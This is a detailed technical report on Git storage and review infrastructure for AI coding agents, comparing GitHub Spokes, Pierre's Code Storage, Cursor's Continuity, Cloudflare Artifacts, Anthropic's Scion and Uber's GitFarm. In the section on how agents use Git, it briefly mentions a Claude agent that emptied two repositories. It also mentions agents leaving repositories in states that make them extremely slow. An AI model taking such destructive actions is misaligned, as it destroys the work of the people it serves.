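GitHub developed Spokes after trying and failing to share one file system among many servers, according to Martí's *Git at any scale*, an August 2026 article from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The article explains that Git jumps around inside a packfile when it reads objects, which is fast on a local disk but slow over a network. Spokes instead keeps complete, ordinary Git repositories on the servers' own disks. GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016), which uses the system's original name, describes three copies of every repository, each on a different server.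 If one server goes offline, Spokes makes new copies of its repositories on other servers.

Pierre's product page credits "Git's three-phase commit protocol" with keeping the replicas consistent, but Git has no such protocol. Three-phase commit, as Martí puts it, is "not related to Git at all". Git supplies a smaller part, the reference transaction. A program can ask Git to lock a ref, check that it has the expected value, and hold the lock until the program either confirms or cancels the change. The host's software has to do everything else. In a Spokes-like system, a push that moves `fix-login` from commit L1 to L2 works like this:

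| Step | What the host's software does | What Git does on each replica |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the pushed packfile to every replica | Stores the objects, which stay hidden because no ref leads to L2 yet |
| 2 | Asks every replica to prepare the change | Locks `fix-login` and checks that it still points to L1 |
| 3 | Counts the answers and announces that the vote succeeded | Keeps the lock |
| 4 | Tells the replicas to finish | Moves `fix-login` to L2 and releases the lock |

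If too few replicas are ready at step 3, the host cancels the change and the branch stays at L1. The replicas receive the packfile, which may be large, before the vote, so they hold the lock only while they exchange short messages. If Code Storage follows this pattern, Pierre's engineers had to build their own coordinator, voting process and system for repairing damaged replicas.

Pierre probably keeps inactive repositories in object storage, a type of service that stores whole files under names and makes its own backup copies. Amazon's S3 is the best-known example. Cold storage is so cheap that Pierre is probably not keeping several live replicas of these repositories on fast disks.

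### What Pierre's speed figures mean

Pierre's figure of "30+" concurrent writes is the number in progress at the same moment, not the number completed per second. Thirty writes at a time works out to 300 per second if each takes a tenth of a second, but only 15 per second if each takes two seconds.

Pierre Computer Company labels its figure of more than 500 Git requests a second to one repository "Seen", which suggests that it comes from ordinary use rather than a controlled test. The figure doesn't distinguish fetches from pushes. A fetch over HTTP usually takes two or three requests, so 500 requests a second might be about 200 fetches a second. That would be plenty for a user's online shop, but a large company's CI jobs could exceed it.

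The only published result from a named customer comes from Lovable. Code Storage helped it cut the time to retrieve code by about 70%, according to *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026), which links to Pierre's own case study. This is a real gain for an app builder, because users wait while the agent loads their project. But the size of the improvement depends on how slow Lovable's previous storage was, so other customers can't expect the same percentage. The figure also covers only reads, so it doesn't show how well Code Storage handles many simultaneous pushes.

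### The case against Spokes

Martí calls Spokes a good design for its time but says it falls short of what agents and monorepos now demand. His employer sells a competing Git host, Origin, so he has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of older systems. But his objections are specific, and some match what GitHub and GitLab have written about their own servers.

His first objection is that writes slow down as a host adds replicas, which is the problem Datadog ran into. A big monorepo needs many replicas to answer its CI jobs, but each one added makes a push more likely to wait for a slow replica, so the host has to choose between fast reads and fast writes. If each server is slow 1% of the time, a push to three replicas waits for a slow one about 3% of the time, and a push to 30 replicas about 26% of the time.

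Distance between replicas has the same effect as a slow server. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) explains that the farther apart they are, the fewer ref updates a repository can accept per second. GitHub's target then was a few updates per second for each repository, which was enough for almost any team of people, but a few hundred agents could exceed it.

Small repositories have the opposite problem. Spokes needs three replicas of even a project that nobody opens, because it could lose data with fewer. Lovable's new repositories stay in hot storage for at least a week, so hot storage holds more than 8 million of them at any time. If Code Storage keeps three replicas of each, as Spokes originally did, it stores over 24 million copies.

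Martí's other main objection is that the host can't treat any replica as disposable, because the replicas are the only authoritative record. The host needs a database that lists each replica's location and a checksum to detect damage. It also has to repair damaged replicas quickly, because if two of three fail, there is no majority and nobody can push. Even routine maintenance is risky, since Git servers regularly have to repack their files, which uses a lot of processor time. If the host accidentally starts repacking two replicas at once, the repository can fail over to other servers.

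GitLab, another large Git host, had similar trouble with its own replicated system, Praefect. *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026), a proposal for GitLab's next storage system, describes Praefect as "a failed design". The voting was unreliable, and the more servers a repository had, the more likely some were to fail during a write. Replicas that fell behind often couldn't catch up, so they couldn't help serve fetches.

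GitHub's experience is the best counterargument. It has run Spokes for about a decade, with far more repositories than Cursor. Some of its slowdowns have had simpler causes than the voting. GitHub (2021) describes a setting that limited how many push operations could run immediately. Engineers raised the limit step by step, found that the servers could handle the full load, and removed the setting. Pushes to monorepos became faster right away, and many errors disappeared.

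Pierre's public descriptions address only part of this criticism. Cold storage greatly reduces the cost of idle repositories, but only after the first week. Pierre also advertises automatic failover when a server breaks and separate deployments for each customer, which would stop one customer's agents from slowing down another's. But the product page doesn't give the number of replicas or specify whether a write waits for all of them or only for the fastest majority. That detail matters most for a customer with one busy repository. If a write waits only for the majority, one slow server doesn't delay it, but Code Storage must then prevent agents from reading old code on a replica that hasn't caught up.

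### Cursor keeps the record in object storage

Cursor's alternative, Continuity, makes the copies on its servers disposable. The authoritative record of each repository is a write-ahead log in S3, and a server that lacks the repository can rebuild it from the log. When an agent pushes, Martí explains, Continuity goes through four steps:

1. The server saves the pushed packfile on its own disk and uploads it to S3 as a new log entry.
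2. Git prepares the ref update on the server's local copy, which confirms that the branch has not moved.
3. The server adds the entry to the log's index, a separate file in S3. S3 accepts the new index only if no other server has changed it in the meantime.
4. The server confirms the push to the agent.

The third step resembles the expected-commit check in Code Storage. Suppose two servers each receive a push and both have version 40 of the index. The first to finish writes version 41. S3 rejects the second server's write, so that server reads version 41, adds its own entry and writes version 42. The servers don't need to vote, and Continuity remains correct even if they temporarily have conflicting information about which of them is in charge. Retries take time, so Cursor normally sends all pushes for a repository to the same server.

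Before a replica serves a fetch, it checks S3 for changes to the index since the replica last updated. Usually there are none, and S3 replies in less than 10 milliseconds. If there are changes, the replica downloads the missing entries first. An agent that pushes a commit can therefore fetch it from any replica a moment later, which Martí considers essential. If three of a hundred CI machines couldn't find the commit they were meant to test, the whole run would fail for no visible reason.

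Replicas don't vote, so Cursor can add as many as a repository needs without slowing pushes. In Cursor's tests, read capacity grew in proportion to the number of replicas, up to 100. A small repository needs only one replica, and an idle repository needs none, since S3 has the log. One server repacks the files, and the others download the result.

Cursor measured 120 pushes a second to its own monorepo with standard S3, and more than 300 with a faster, more expensive type of S3. If 1,000 agents pushed at once, the last would wait about eight seconds at the lower rate, compared with a minute in the earlier example of a single queue. Continuity also puts all pushes to a repository in one order, but it can record several with a single index update. That weakens the case for giving up the single order, as Pando does, at least for companies smaller than OpenAI.

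Entire, a startup founded by a former chief executive of GitHub, reports even higher rates. In its own test with simulated clients, it measured about 586 pushes a second to one repository and about 570,000 clones an hour, according to *Former GitHub CEO unveils distributed Git network built for AI coding agents*. Cursor used a real monorepo, and the rate depends heavily on the size of the repository and of each push, so the two results don't show which system is faster.

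Continuity's dependence on S3 is its main weakness. During an S3 outage, Continuity couldn't accept pushes or check that a replica was current before a fetch. The first fetch after a quiet period also has to wait while the server rebuilds the repository.

Cursor could have avoided the log by putting packfiles in object storage and refs in a database. Azure DevOps does this, and Pando splits them in a similar way. Martí acknowledges that a database handles large ref updates well, but Cursor didn't want to operate one and keep it consistent with the packfiles.

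Neither Cursor nor GitLab wanted to drop packfiles and put every Git object in a database. Git finds objects one after another, because it has to read a commit to learn the hash of its parent. If each lookup over the network takes 5 milliseconds, listing the last 1,000 commits takes 5 seconds. Google once tried a version of storing Git objects in a database. Ordinary operations were fast enough, but it abandoned the design because clones were too slow.

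### GitHub's load and its new architecture

By August 2026, GitHub was receiving about 2.9 billion commits a month, or roughly 1,100 a second, and its users were merging 130 million pull requests a month. GitHub published these figures after an outage on August 17. Goodtech's *GitHub Universe 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure from GitHub's annual conference in October, 7.4 billion commits a month. Two months of growth can hardly explain the difference, so the figures probably measure different things.

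GitHub also had outages in February and April. It responded by adding hardware, more than 3 million processor cores by August and 4 million by late October. But its data centers were running out of electricity, so it also sped up its move to Azure, the cloud service of its owner, Microsoft. More hardware doesn't remove the limits in Spokes. *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026) explains that writes are growing faster and faster, which can strain systems that all repositories depend on.

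ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure* (2026), a Russian report on GitHub's plans, explains how the move to Azure made the limit on writes more urgent. Most repositories now have five replicas, two of them in Azure. A majority is enough to accept a write, but Spokes waits for every healthy replica until a time limit runs out. It also locks the whole repository during the write, so the slowest replica determines how many writes the repository can accept. The Azure replicas are about 1,600 kilometers from GitHub's own data centers, and a round trip takes about 25 milliseconds.

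Suppose the replicas in GitHub's own data centers answer in 3 milliseconds and a write takes three rounds:

| | Slowest replica | Time for one write | Most writes per second to the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replicas in GitHub's data centers | 3 ms | 9 ms | About 111 |
| Two replicas in Azure | 25 ms | 75 ms | About 13 |

Real writes take longer because the servers also have to save and check data. For most repositories, even 13 writes a second is far more than needed. GitHub could therefore copy 99.99999% of its repositories to Azure, as GitHub's *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (2026) reports. The rest, one in ten million, are among the busiest on the site. If GitHub had 500 million repositories, that would be 50.

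GitHub's solution is to lock individual refs instead of the whole repository, much as Pando orders updates by branch. If 50 agents push to 50 branches, each push in the example still takes 75 milliseconds, but they can all run at the same time. In GitHub's internal tests, repositories accepted three to four times as many writes to different refs. That gain is much smaller than the number of branches would allow, so other bottlenecks must remain.

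Next, GitHub wants to separate reads from writes. Reads outnumber writes by between 100 and 1,000 to one in most repositories. The same servers now handle both, so a burst of fetches from CI jobs can take memory and processor time away from pushes. As a start, GitHub has designed a "virtual write replica", a server that takes part in the vote and saves each write to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's equivalent of S3, but doesn't answer fetches. It can combine writes to unrelated branches into one upload, as Continuity does.

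Once object storage has a complete copy of a repository, GitHub could add servers that only answer fetches and read from that copy. These servers wouldn't have to vote on writes, so they wouldn't slow them down. GitHub would then have adopted much of Cursor's design while keeping Spokes running throughout the change. Unlike Cursor, GitHub can't start with an empty system, because it has hundreds of millions of repositories in daily use.

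GitHub wants thousands of agents to be able to push to a single repository at once, according to *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (GitHub, 2026), published on November 5, the day after OpenAI announced the Pierre acquisition. The work is only partly complete. Azure handles about half of its Git traffic, up from none before August 2025, when GitHub placed the first replica there. But in late October, GitHub still described locking by ref as the way it will move the busiest repositories. LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) likewise reports that GitHub intends to separate storage from computing. GitHub expects to finish moving to several Azure regions in early 2027, according to Goodtech.

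### GitLab's proposal

GitLab has a more basic problem than GitHub, because a single server handles all the work for each repository. A busier repository needs a bigger server, and some servers can't be made any bigger. One clone of GitLab's own main repository takes 4 to 6 GB of memory while the server builds the packfile, so a server with 64 GB could handle about a dozen such clones at once, however many processors it had. pks-gitlab reports a significant rise in requests from agents.

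The proposal, from June 2026, would keep the authoritative copy in object storage and use the servers' disks as caches. Each version of a repository would have a manifest, a file that lists that version's packfiles and ref tables. To accept a push, a server would upload the new files and a new manifest, then claim the next version number. Object storage would let only one server claim each number.

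Suppose two servers start from version 7. Agent A pushes to `fix-login` through one and agent B pushes to `fix-cart` through the other. If A's server claims version 8 first, B's server compares the refs in three manifests: version 7, A's version 8 and its own. The agents changed different branches, so B's server combines both changes and claims version 9. If both agents had moved `fix-login` to different commits, B's server would reject agent B's push. Git uses the same three-way comparison to merge files.

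A fetch that begins at version 7 would keep reading version 7 even if other agents push in the meantime. The disadvantage is extra delay, because a server must check object storage for the current version before every operation and download any files it lacks. GitLab lists this delay among the risks it still has to test.

GitLab has not yet committed to the proposal. It would introduce the changes in four stages, starting with refs. The last two stages, object storage and clusters of servers, would be reserved for GitLab.com and large customers. According to the proposal's work tracker, *Next Gen Git*, engineers were still preparing the speed tests in mid-2026.

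### Cloudflare Artifacts

Cloudflare's Artifacts is the closest rival to Code Storage among established companies' products, though its server design is very different. Both let software create millions of repositories, work with ordinary Git as well as an API, and are sold to platforms that store their customers' code.

Each repository in Artifacts has its own Durable Object, a small program with a private database that Cloudflare starts when a request arrives. Mulroy, Carey and Silverlock explain in *Artifacts* that the program stores Git objects in this database and splits large ones across several rows. The database is next to the program rather than across a network, which avoids the slow lookups that ruled out databases for Cursor and GitLab. Cloudflare wrote its own Git server for this, and it takes up only about 100 KB.

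A Durable Object has about 128 MB of memory, which can't hold a large repository all at once, so the server has to pass data along in pieces. To save work, it keeps the differences between file versions that arrive with a push and sends them out again when a client can use them. Pando reuses whole packfiles for a similar reason.

This design suits Cloudflare's advice to give every agent its own repository. Ten thousand agents then use 10,000 Durable Objects, and no agent waits for another. The design is much less suited to 10,000 agents in one monorepo, because they would all depend on the same small Durable Object. Code Storage should handle that case better because it keeps several full replicas of a repository.

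Cloudflare's launch prices also favor different customers than Code Storage's do. Cloudflare charges $0.50 per GB a month for storage, whether or not anyone uses the repository. For a 100 MB project uploaded once and abandoned, Artifacts is cheaper for the first two months, and Code Storage is cheaper after that because of its cold rate. The difference is larger for busy projects, because Cloudflare charges $0.15 per 1,000 operations regardless of their size. A thousand clones of a 100 MB project would cost 15 cents in Artifacts and $15 in Code Storage, which charges for the 100 GB of data.

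Cloudflare released a separate tool, ArtifactFS, for repositories that take too long to clone. It first downloads the list of files and lets the agent start work, then fetches the contents in the background, beginning with the code and settings files that agents usually need. If the agent opens a file that has not arrived, the agent has to wait. Cloudflare's example is a 2.4 GB repository that takes almost two minutes to clone, and the company wanted the agent to start work within 10 to 15 seconds.

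Cutting 90 to 100 seconds from each of 10,000 jobs would save at most 278 hours of sandbox time, not the 2,778 hours that Mulroy and colleagues calculate. ArtifactFS works with any Git host, so Code Storage customers can use it.

Cloudflare's Artifacts began as a private beta in 2026, with a public beta planned for early May. According to the Artifacts documentation, it is now available to customers with a paid plan for Workers, Cloudflare's service for running code.

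### The designs side by side

The newer designs mostly move the authoritative copy from the Git servers to storage that several servers can share. As far as Pierre has described it, Code Storage still follows the older pattern for active repositories.

| System | Authoritative copy | What a write waits for | Whom it serves | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Storage | Replicas on Pierre's servers, with cold storage for inactive repositories | A quorum of replicas | Companies whose products generate code | Yes |
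| GitHub's Spokes | Replicas on GitHub's servers | All healthy replicas, up to a time limit, with the whole repository locked | All GitHub users | Yes |
| GitHub's new architecture | Replicas at first, with object storage as an additional voter | A quorum, with only the affected ref locked | All GitHub users, especially those with the busiest repositories | Partly; GitHub was still introducing it in late 2026 |
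| Continuity | A log in S3 | The upload to S3 and an update of the log's index | Cursor and customers of Origin | Yes |
| GitLab's proposal | Object storage | The upload and a claim to the next version number | GitLab.com and large customers | No |
| Cloudflare Artifacts | A separate database for each repository | That repository's Durable Object | Developers who build on Cloudflare | Yes |
| Pando | Packfiles in shared storage and refs in a distributed database | Earlier updates to the same branch | OpenAI's own engineers and agents | Yes |

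## Is Git the right foundation for coding agents?

All the systems compared above still use Git. But in October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described Scion, a version control system it had built to replace Git for its own code.

Complaints about Git can concern Git itself (its storage format and the principle that every clone is a complete repository), the servers that deliver the code, or how a company divides work among its agents. A company can fix the last two without giving up Git.

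### The case for keeping Git

Mulroy and colleagues argue that agents can use Git immediately because most models have seen so much of it in training. If Cloudflare had invented its own protocol for Artifacts, customers would have to give their agents instructions, a special command-line tool or access to documentation. An agent that receives a Git address can run `git clone`.

Pierre Computer Company emphasizes exact states, which developers can "pin in prompts, evals, and rollbacks". Evals are tests of how well an AI system performs. To find out whether a new model repairs the login form better than the old one, the app builder could start both models from commit B and run the same tests on their results. If one model started from a newer version of `main`, its task would be slightly different and the comparison would be less fair.

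Other version control systems can also restore exact states, so Pierre's argument works better against the home-made storage Pierre was criticizing (files in S3 and versions in a database) than against a system like Scion.

OpenAI kept Git partly so that its engineers and agents could work as before. Compatibility with Git matters even more for Codex, whose users keep their code on GitHub and other Git hosts. If Codex stored code in a new format, OpenAI would have to convert each repository at the start of a task and convert the result back at the end.

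In *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom*, Dohmke (2026) expects Git to last another 20 years because so many tools and companies depend on it. He founded Entire, which sells a Git host for agents. That dependence is a good reason for most companies to stay with Git, but it isn't evidence that Git suits agents.

### How well agents use Git

Mulroy and colleagues write that agents know both Git's usual commands and its edge cases, but they give no test results. *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, from typesanitizer, describes less encouraging experience with large repositories. Its writer works on source control at the data company Databricks, where the job has included building safeguards against agents that leave Git repositories in a state that makes them extremely slow.

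Knowing the commands also doesn't prevent bad decisions, as the Claude agent that emptied two repositories showed.

Scion is a better test of Cloudflare's argument than these anecdotes. Anthropic built it in 2026 and hasn't released it, so Claude can't have learned it from years of public code and tutorials, as it learned Git. Yet *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes an engineer on the project who calls Claude "by far the heaviest user of Scion". Anthropic now merges more than 30,000 changes a day with Scion.

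Anthropic has advantages that most companies lack. It controls the model, the tools and the instructions, and Scion's servers do much of the work that an agent would otherwise do with Git commands. A host like Code Storage has customers who use many models, so it benefits more from a system that all those models can already use. Even so, Scion shows that agents can work productively with an unfamiliar system.

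Researchers could measure how much an agent's familiarity with Git helps by giving it the same jobs in Git and in a new system with a page of instructions. The jobs should include awkward ones, such as recovering a deleted branch, because routine commits are easy in either system.

### Why Anthropic replaced Git

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. *Anthropic Scion* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the company's post, reports that the history of `main` in Anthropic's monorepo is almost 100 GB and a compressed copy of the current files is more than 25 GB. CI alone checks out the code about 25 million times a day. If every checkout downloaded 25 GB, the total would be 625 petabytes a day, several hundred times what Pando sends.

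Anthropic never transferred that much because it used Git's existing remedies, including shallow clones. Partial clones delayed downloading some objects until a command needed them, and sparse checkouts put only selected directories on disk. The company also ran several hundred internal mirrors (servers that hold copies of the repository) and stored snapshots that new machines could start from.

These measures worked less well as merges became more frequent. Suppose Anthropic made a snapshot at midnight and a machine started from it at noon. If merges were spread evenly over the day, the machine would have been about 1,250 changes behind in May and 15,000 behind in September. Partial clones caused trouble with commands that read history. For example, `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line, needs old versions that a partial clone may not have.

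Anthropic concluded that it was taking on overhead for Git features it didn't use, such as reading history without a network connection. Martí notes that Torvalds designed Git for Linux, an unusually decentralized project with many maintainers. Anthropic had one authoritative copy of its code, and most of the clients were agents and automated jobs that were always online.

### How Scion works

Scion moves most of the work from the user's machine to the servers:

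| | Git | Scion |
|---|---|---|
| What a machine downloads | By default, the whole repository | Only the data it requests |
| Where users create commits | On their own machine, before a push | On the server |
| What a commit records | The top-level tree of the whole project | A list of the files that changed |
| How programs read history | From a local copy or the host's API | Through Scion's API |
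| Files on the user's disk | By default, all of them | Optional, and usually only some |
| How the server stores files | In packfiles, which it has to repack regularly | As separate compressed files in blob storage, with no repacking |

Scion's version of a commit is a changeset. If an agent fixes the login form by editing `src/auth.ts`, Scion saves the new file contents and creates a changeset that lists `src/auth.ts` with a pointer to those contents. It also contains the usual commit details, such as the author and parents.

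This format makes it easier for many agents to add to `main`. Suppose agents A and B both start from commit M1. Agent A changes `src/auth.ts`, agent B changes `src/cart.ts`, and agent A finishes first. Git would reject agent B's push to `main`, and agent B would have to combine the changes itself. Scion can rebase agent B's change, or reapply it on top of the newer version. The changesets list different files, so the server can detect that the edits don't overlap and create the new changeset itself. According to *Anthropic Scion*, the work this takes depends on the size of the change, not the size of the repository.

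The disadvantage is that a server can't answer many common questions directly from a list of changed files. To find out who last edited line 10 of `src/auth.ts`, it might have to search thousands of changesets. Scion therefore maintains extra indexes, which Anthropic calls derived data. *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that Scion calculates the index entry for each changeset from the entries for its parents. To update the history of `src/auth.ts`, for example, it can add the new change to the parent's list of changes to the file instead of reading the whole history again. Anthropic can calculate an index immediately or wait until somebody needs it.

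Scion also differs from Pando and Code Storage in its use of branches. Anthropic discourages all branches except `main` and release branches, because all the servers have to agree on where each branch points. Agents don't need a branch to share unfinished work, since a changeset is available everywhere as soon as the server creates it.

### What Anthropic gained and what it cost

Newman (2026) quotes the company's results in *Anthropic's Scion*. Scion needs one two-hundredth of the processor capacity and memory that the Git mirrors needed. CI and research jobs check out code in seconds instead of minutes, and CI has regained 25% of its processor capacity.

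These are large gains, but Anthropic compared Scion with hundreds of mirrors that had become hard to operate, not with a rebuilt Git server such as Pando. Much of the improvement probably comes from sending each machine fewer files and doing shared work once on the servers. The figures therefore don't show how much Anthropic gained by abandoning Git's format.

In five months, a team of seven built Scion, along with Antique, a code review tool, and several related systems, and moved the whole company to them. That is about three person-years of work, not counting the agents. Newman compares it with a similar migration at Google, which took more than four years and a larger team, although Google's task was harder.

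The team also had a proven design to follow. Rain Paharia led the design of the storage format for Mononoke, Meta's source control server. In *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (sunshowers blog, 2026), Paharia argues that Scion's changesets are the same as Mononoke's and alleges that some people worked on both projects. Paharia mainly objects that Anthropic didn't give credit. Anthropic updated its post on October 15 to describe the earlier projects in more detail. Paharia still considers the five months "quite an achievement". A company without a design to copy should expect to need longer.

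Anthropic also has to maintain Scion by itself, and tools that expect a Git repository won't work with it unless someone adapts them. The company doesn't plan to release Scion and doesn't present it as a general replacement for Git. Most companies have far fewer merges, so they would get much less benefit from the same work.

Companies can adopt some of Scion's ideas without leaving Git. *gitai* (2026) describes a project by an independent developer who added server-side rebasing to Gitaly, GitLab's Git server. In a test on one laptop, 50 agents sent 250 changes to a single branch:

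| | Changes handled in batches | No batches |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that reached the branch | 200 of 250 (80%) | 99 of 250 (40%) |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 12.7 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Batching doubled the number of successful changes but made the slowest requests somewhat slower. The test shows that a Git server can take over combining changes, as Code Storage does more simply when it retries a merge. But it ran a first version of gitai on a laptop, so it can't predict how gitai would perform at a large company.

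### Large repositories in short-lived sandboxes

Many companies share Anthropic's problem with large clones, even if they have far fewer agents. *GitFarm* (Dwivedi, Hacholli and Bettigole, 2026) reports that cloning Uber's monorepo of Go code takes about 15 minutes. If an agent then needs five minutes to fix a bug, cloning takes up three quarters of the sandbox's time.

A shallow clone is faster, but Git may be unable to find the common ancestor of two branches if the clone doesn't include enough history. Cloudflare's ArtifactFS uses a partial clone instead. Dwivedi and colleagues object that many tools for large monorepos don't work properly with partial clones. With either kind of clone, the Git server still has to prepare data for each client.

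Uber's solution, GitFarm, keeps copies of its monorepos ready on a group of servers and runs Git commands there for other programs. It works in four steps:

1. Each server keeps a clone of the repository. It fetches new commits as they appear and checks again every five minutes in case it missed any.
2. The server uses this clone to prepare a pool of working copies. One copy can take up to three minutes to create, so the server makes them in advance.
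3. When a program sends a request, GitFarm connects a waiting copy to a waiting sandbox. This usually takes less than a second.
4. The program sends its Git commands and receives the results. It can use the result of one command in the next.

One Uber service looks up which team owns each part of the code. It used to keep complete copies of every monorepo on six machines:

| | Before GitFarm | With GitFarm |
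|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | 15 to 20 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Processor cores | More than 70 | 16 |
| Memory | 400 to 600 GB | 32 GB |

Another service audits changes that bypassed code review. Its median job time fell from 110–160 seconds to 20–30 seconds with GitFarm. Previously, each job had to start a CI worker and update the repository just to run a few Git commands.

GitFarm needs a lot of disk space in return. In the evaluation, each server kept 30 copies of the Go monorepo, which took up about 900 GB. If all the copies are in use, GitFarm rejects further requests.

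Uber built GitFarm for automated services, and its results may not carry over to coding agents. A service that reads a few files can finish within seconds, but an agent may edit and test code for hours, and GitFarm limits a session to 30 minutes. Sandbox providers could still adopt GitFarm's idea of a pool by preparing sandboxes that already contain the repository, so that each agent would only have to fetch the latest commits.

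Slow clones are mainly a distribution problem, which companies can reduce while keeping Git's format. Anthropic tried several such methods before it built Scion, so they have limits. But Uber's results suggest that a company with a few large monorepos should try ready-made copies of them before it considers a new version control system.

### Recording the reasons for a change

Dohmke's main criticism of Git is that it records what changed but not why. A commit message like "Fix login form" doesn't include the user's request, the solutions the agent rejected or the test that changed its approach. This matters more with agents because a developer can't go back to a finished session six months later and ask about the reasoning behind a change.

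Git can store much of this information. A commit message can be as long as the author likes, and an agent can save its prompt in a Git note or an ordinary file. Cloudflare gives each session of its internal agents its own repository in Artifacts and stores both the files and the conversation there. A colleague can return to any point in the session, see what the agent had been told and continue from there in a separate copy.

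Git notes have two practical weaknesses. Git doesn't normally fetch them with a branch, so a developer may clone a repository without noticing they exist. They also belong to particular commits, so if a company squashes 30 session commits into one commit on `main`, the notes on the original 30 don't move to the new one. The program that merges the work has to copy them or add a link to the session.

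Storing everything can cause problems too. A session may contain thousands of lines of test output, or a password that the agent read from a settings file. Companies may prefer to keep the full session elsewhere, with tighter access, and put its identifier in the commit message.

This objection does concern Git's format, since a commit has no separate fields for a prompt or a session. A shared convention for recording them in Git notes or commit messages would solve most of the problem. Scion's changesets contain roughly the same details as Git commits, so switching to a format like Scion's wouldn't solve it by itself.

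### Merges that ignore the meaning of code

Because Git merges code as text, it can report conflicts between changes that would work together and accept changes that don't. Forge's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* explains that separate working directories stop agents from overwriting each other's files but leave them unaware of each other's decisions. For example, two agents may both change how login works, or choose the same number for a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. Many projects number these scripts to run them in order.

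| What the two agents do | Result of the Git merge | Effect on the program | What can find the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the same timeout to different values | Conflict | None until someone chooses a value | Git |
| Add two unrelated functions at the same place in a file | Conflict | Both functions would have worked | A merge tool that analyses the code's structure |
| Create different migrations numbered 42, in separate files | Clean | The database update may fail or leave one out | An automatic check for duplicate numbers |
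| One renames `user_id` to `id` in the login service; the other builds a page that reads `user_id` | Clean | The new page fails | A test that uses the page and the service together |

Better merge software can help with the second case. Git lets a project choose a different merge program for certain file types, so a team can adopt a tool that recognizes functions and leave its old commits unchanged.

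No merge tool will reliably find the last problem, because each edit is correct on its own. Code Storage's merge preview would report this merge as clean too. Scion's server-side rebasing has the same limitation, since edits to separate files can still break the program.

Forge examined the logs of four Codex sessions on authentication, server rendering, onboarding and release control. It argues from examples like these and doesn't measure how often conflicts occur. The gitai test doesn't measure this either, because it counted changes that reached the branch, not combinations of changes that broke the program.

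Even a low rate becomes a problem when many agents work at once, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Suppose any two branches have a 2% chance of conflicting:

| Agents working at once | Pairs of branches | Expected number of conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 24.5 |

The 2% is only an illustration. Agents would conflict far more often if they all worked on the login form, and less often if they worked on unrelated services.

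### Testing and dividing the work

Tests can catch many of the clean merges that break a program, but it is hard to test every combination of changes at Anthropic's rate of 30,000 merges a day. At that rate, `main` changes about every three seconds, so roughly 200 other changes will reach it during a ten-minute test run. A company that tested changes one at a time, each with the latest `main`, could merge only 144 a day.

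Large companies therefore use merge queues, such as Uber's SubmitQueue, which decide the order of changes and test them before they reach `main`. Some queues test changes in batches. If a batch contains 200 changes and each has a 1% chance of breaking the program, the whole batch passes only about 13% of the time. When one bad change makes the batch fail, the queue can find it by repeatedly splitting the batch in half, which takes about eight more rounds of tests. Smaller batches pass more often but require more test runs.

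Companies can avoid some of this work by dividing tasks more carefully. If one agent will change the login service and another will build a page that depends on it, the coordinator can have the first finish before the second starts, or settle the field names in advance and give them to both. It can also assign migration numbers instead of letting each agent pick the next free one.

This coordination takes time and reduces the number of agents that can work at once. For a small change, it may be quicker to let two agents work independently and repair any conflict afterwards, but planning usually takes less work when changing a login service that 40 other services use. A company would face the same choice with Git, Pando or Scion.

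## How do people and agents review agent-written code?

Before a change reaches `main`, a person or another agent normally has to decide whether it does what the user wanted. Review becomes the slow step when agents write code faster than people can read it. Suppose a developer runs three agents, and each finishes a 300-line change every hour. If the developer can carefully read 400 lines an hour, the backlog grows by 500 lines an hour and reaches 3,000 lines after six hours, which would take seven and a half hours to read. A fourth agent would only lengthen the backlog. While a change waits, other changes are merged into `main`, which makes a conflict more likely.

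OpenAI's weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026, according to *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), a third-party article. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that severe bugs are more likely when there is more code than people can check. Companies can help people read code faster, as Pierre's display tools are meant to do, or give part of the reading to an AI reviewer such as Codex.

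### Trees, Diffs and Highlights

The Codex app already uses two of Pierre's open-source libraries, Trees and Diffs. Trees shows a project's folders and files. It marks files as added, modified or deleted, and flags every folder that contains a change, according to Pierre Computer Company's *Trees*. A reviewer who expects the login fix to affect `src/auth.ts` and one test can quickly see whether the agent has also edited the deployment settings.

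Diffs shows changes in one column or with the old and new versions side by side. An application can attach comments to a line in either version. Pierre Computer Company's *@pierre/diffs*, the library's documentation, describes supplying a change either as two complete files or as a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines with a few unchanged ones around them. With a patch alone, the reviewer can't open the rest of the file, which matters if the new password check depends on a function 40 lines higher up. The application can load the full files later.

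In Diffs' edit mode, a reviewer can correct a line, such as one with a misspelled variable, inside the diff instead of writing a comment, waiting for the agent to fix it and reading the new diff. Edit mode has an undo history, search and markers for problems that code-checking tools find. If the reviewer adds lines above a comment, Diffs moves the comment down with the code it refers to. The application still has to save the correction, usually as a new commit, and the tests that passed on the agent's commit should run again.

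Pierre's Highlights colors code so that keywords, names and text are easier to tell apart. It is still in beta and supports 84 languages. In Pierre Computer Company's own test, described in *Highlights, from Pierre*, it colored a 517 KiB TypeScript file 298 times as fast as Shiki, the highlighter on which Diffs was built, and used about a third as much memory as the leaner version of Shiki. A reviewer would hardly notice the difference on a typical file, which Shiki can color in a few milliseconds. The speed is more useful when Highlights has to color code as an agent writes it on screen.

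### How very large diffs stay fast

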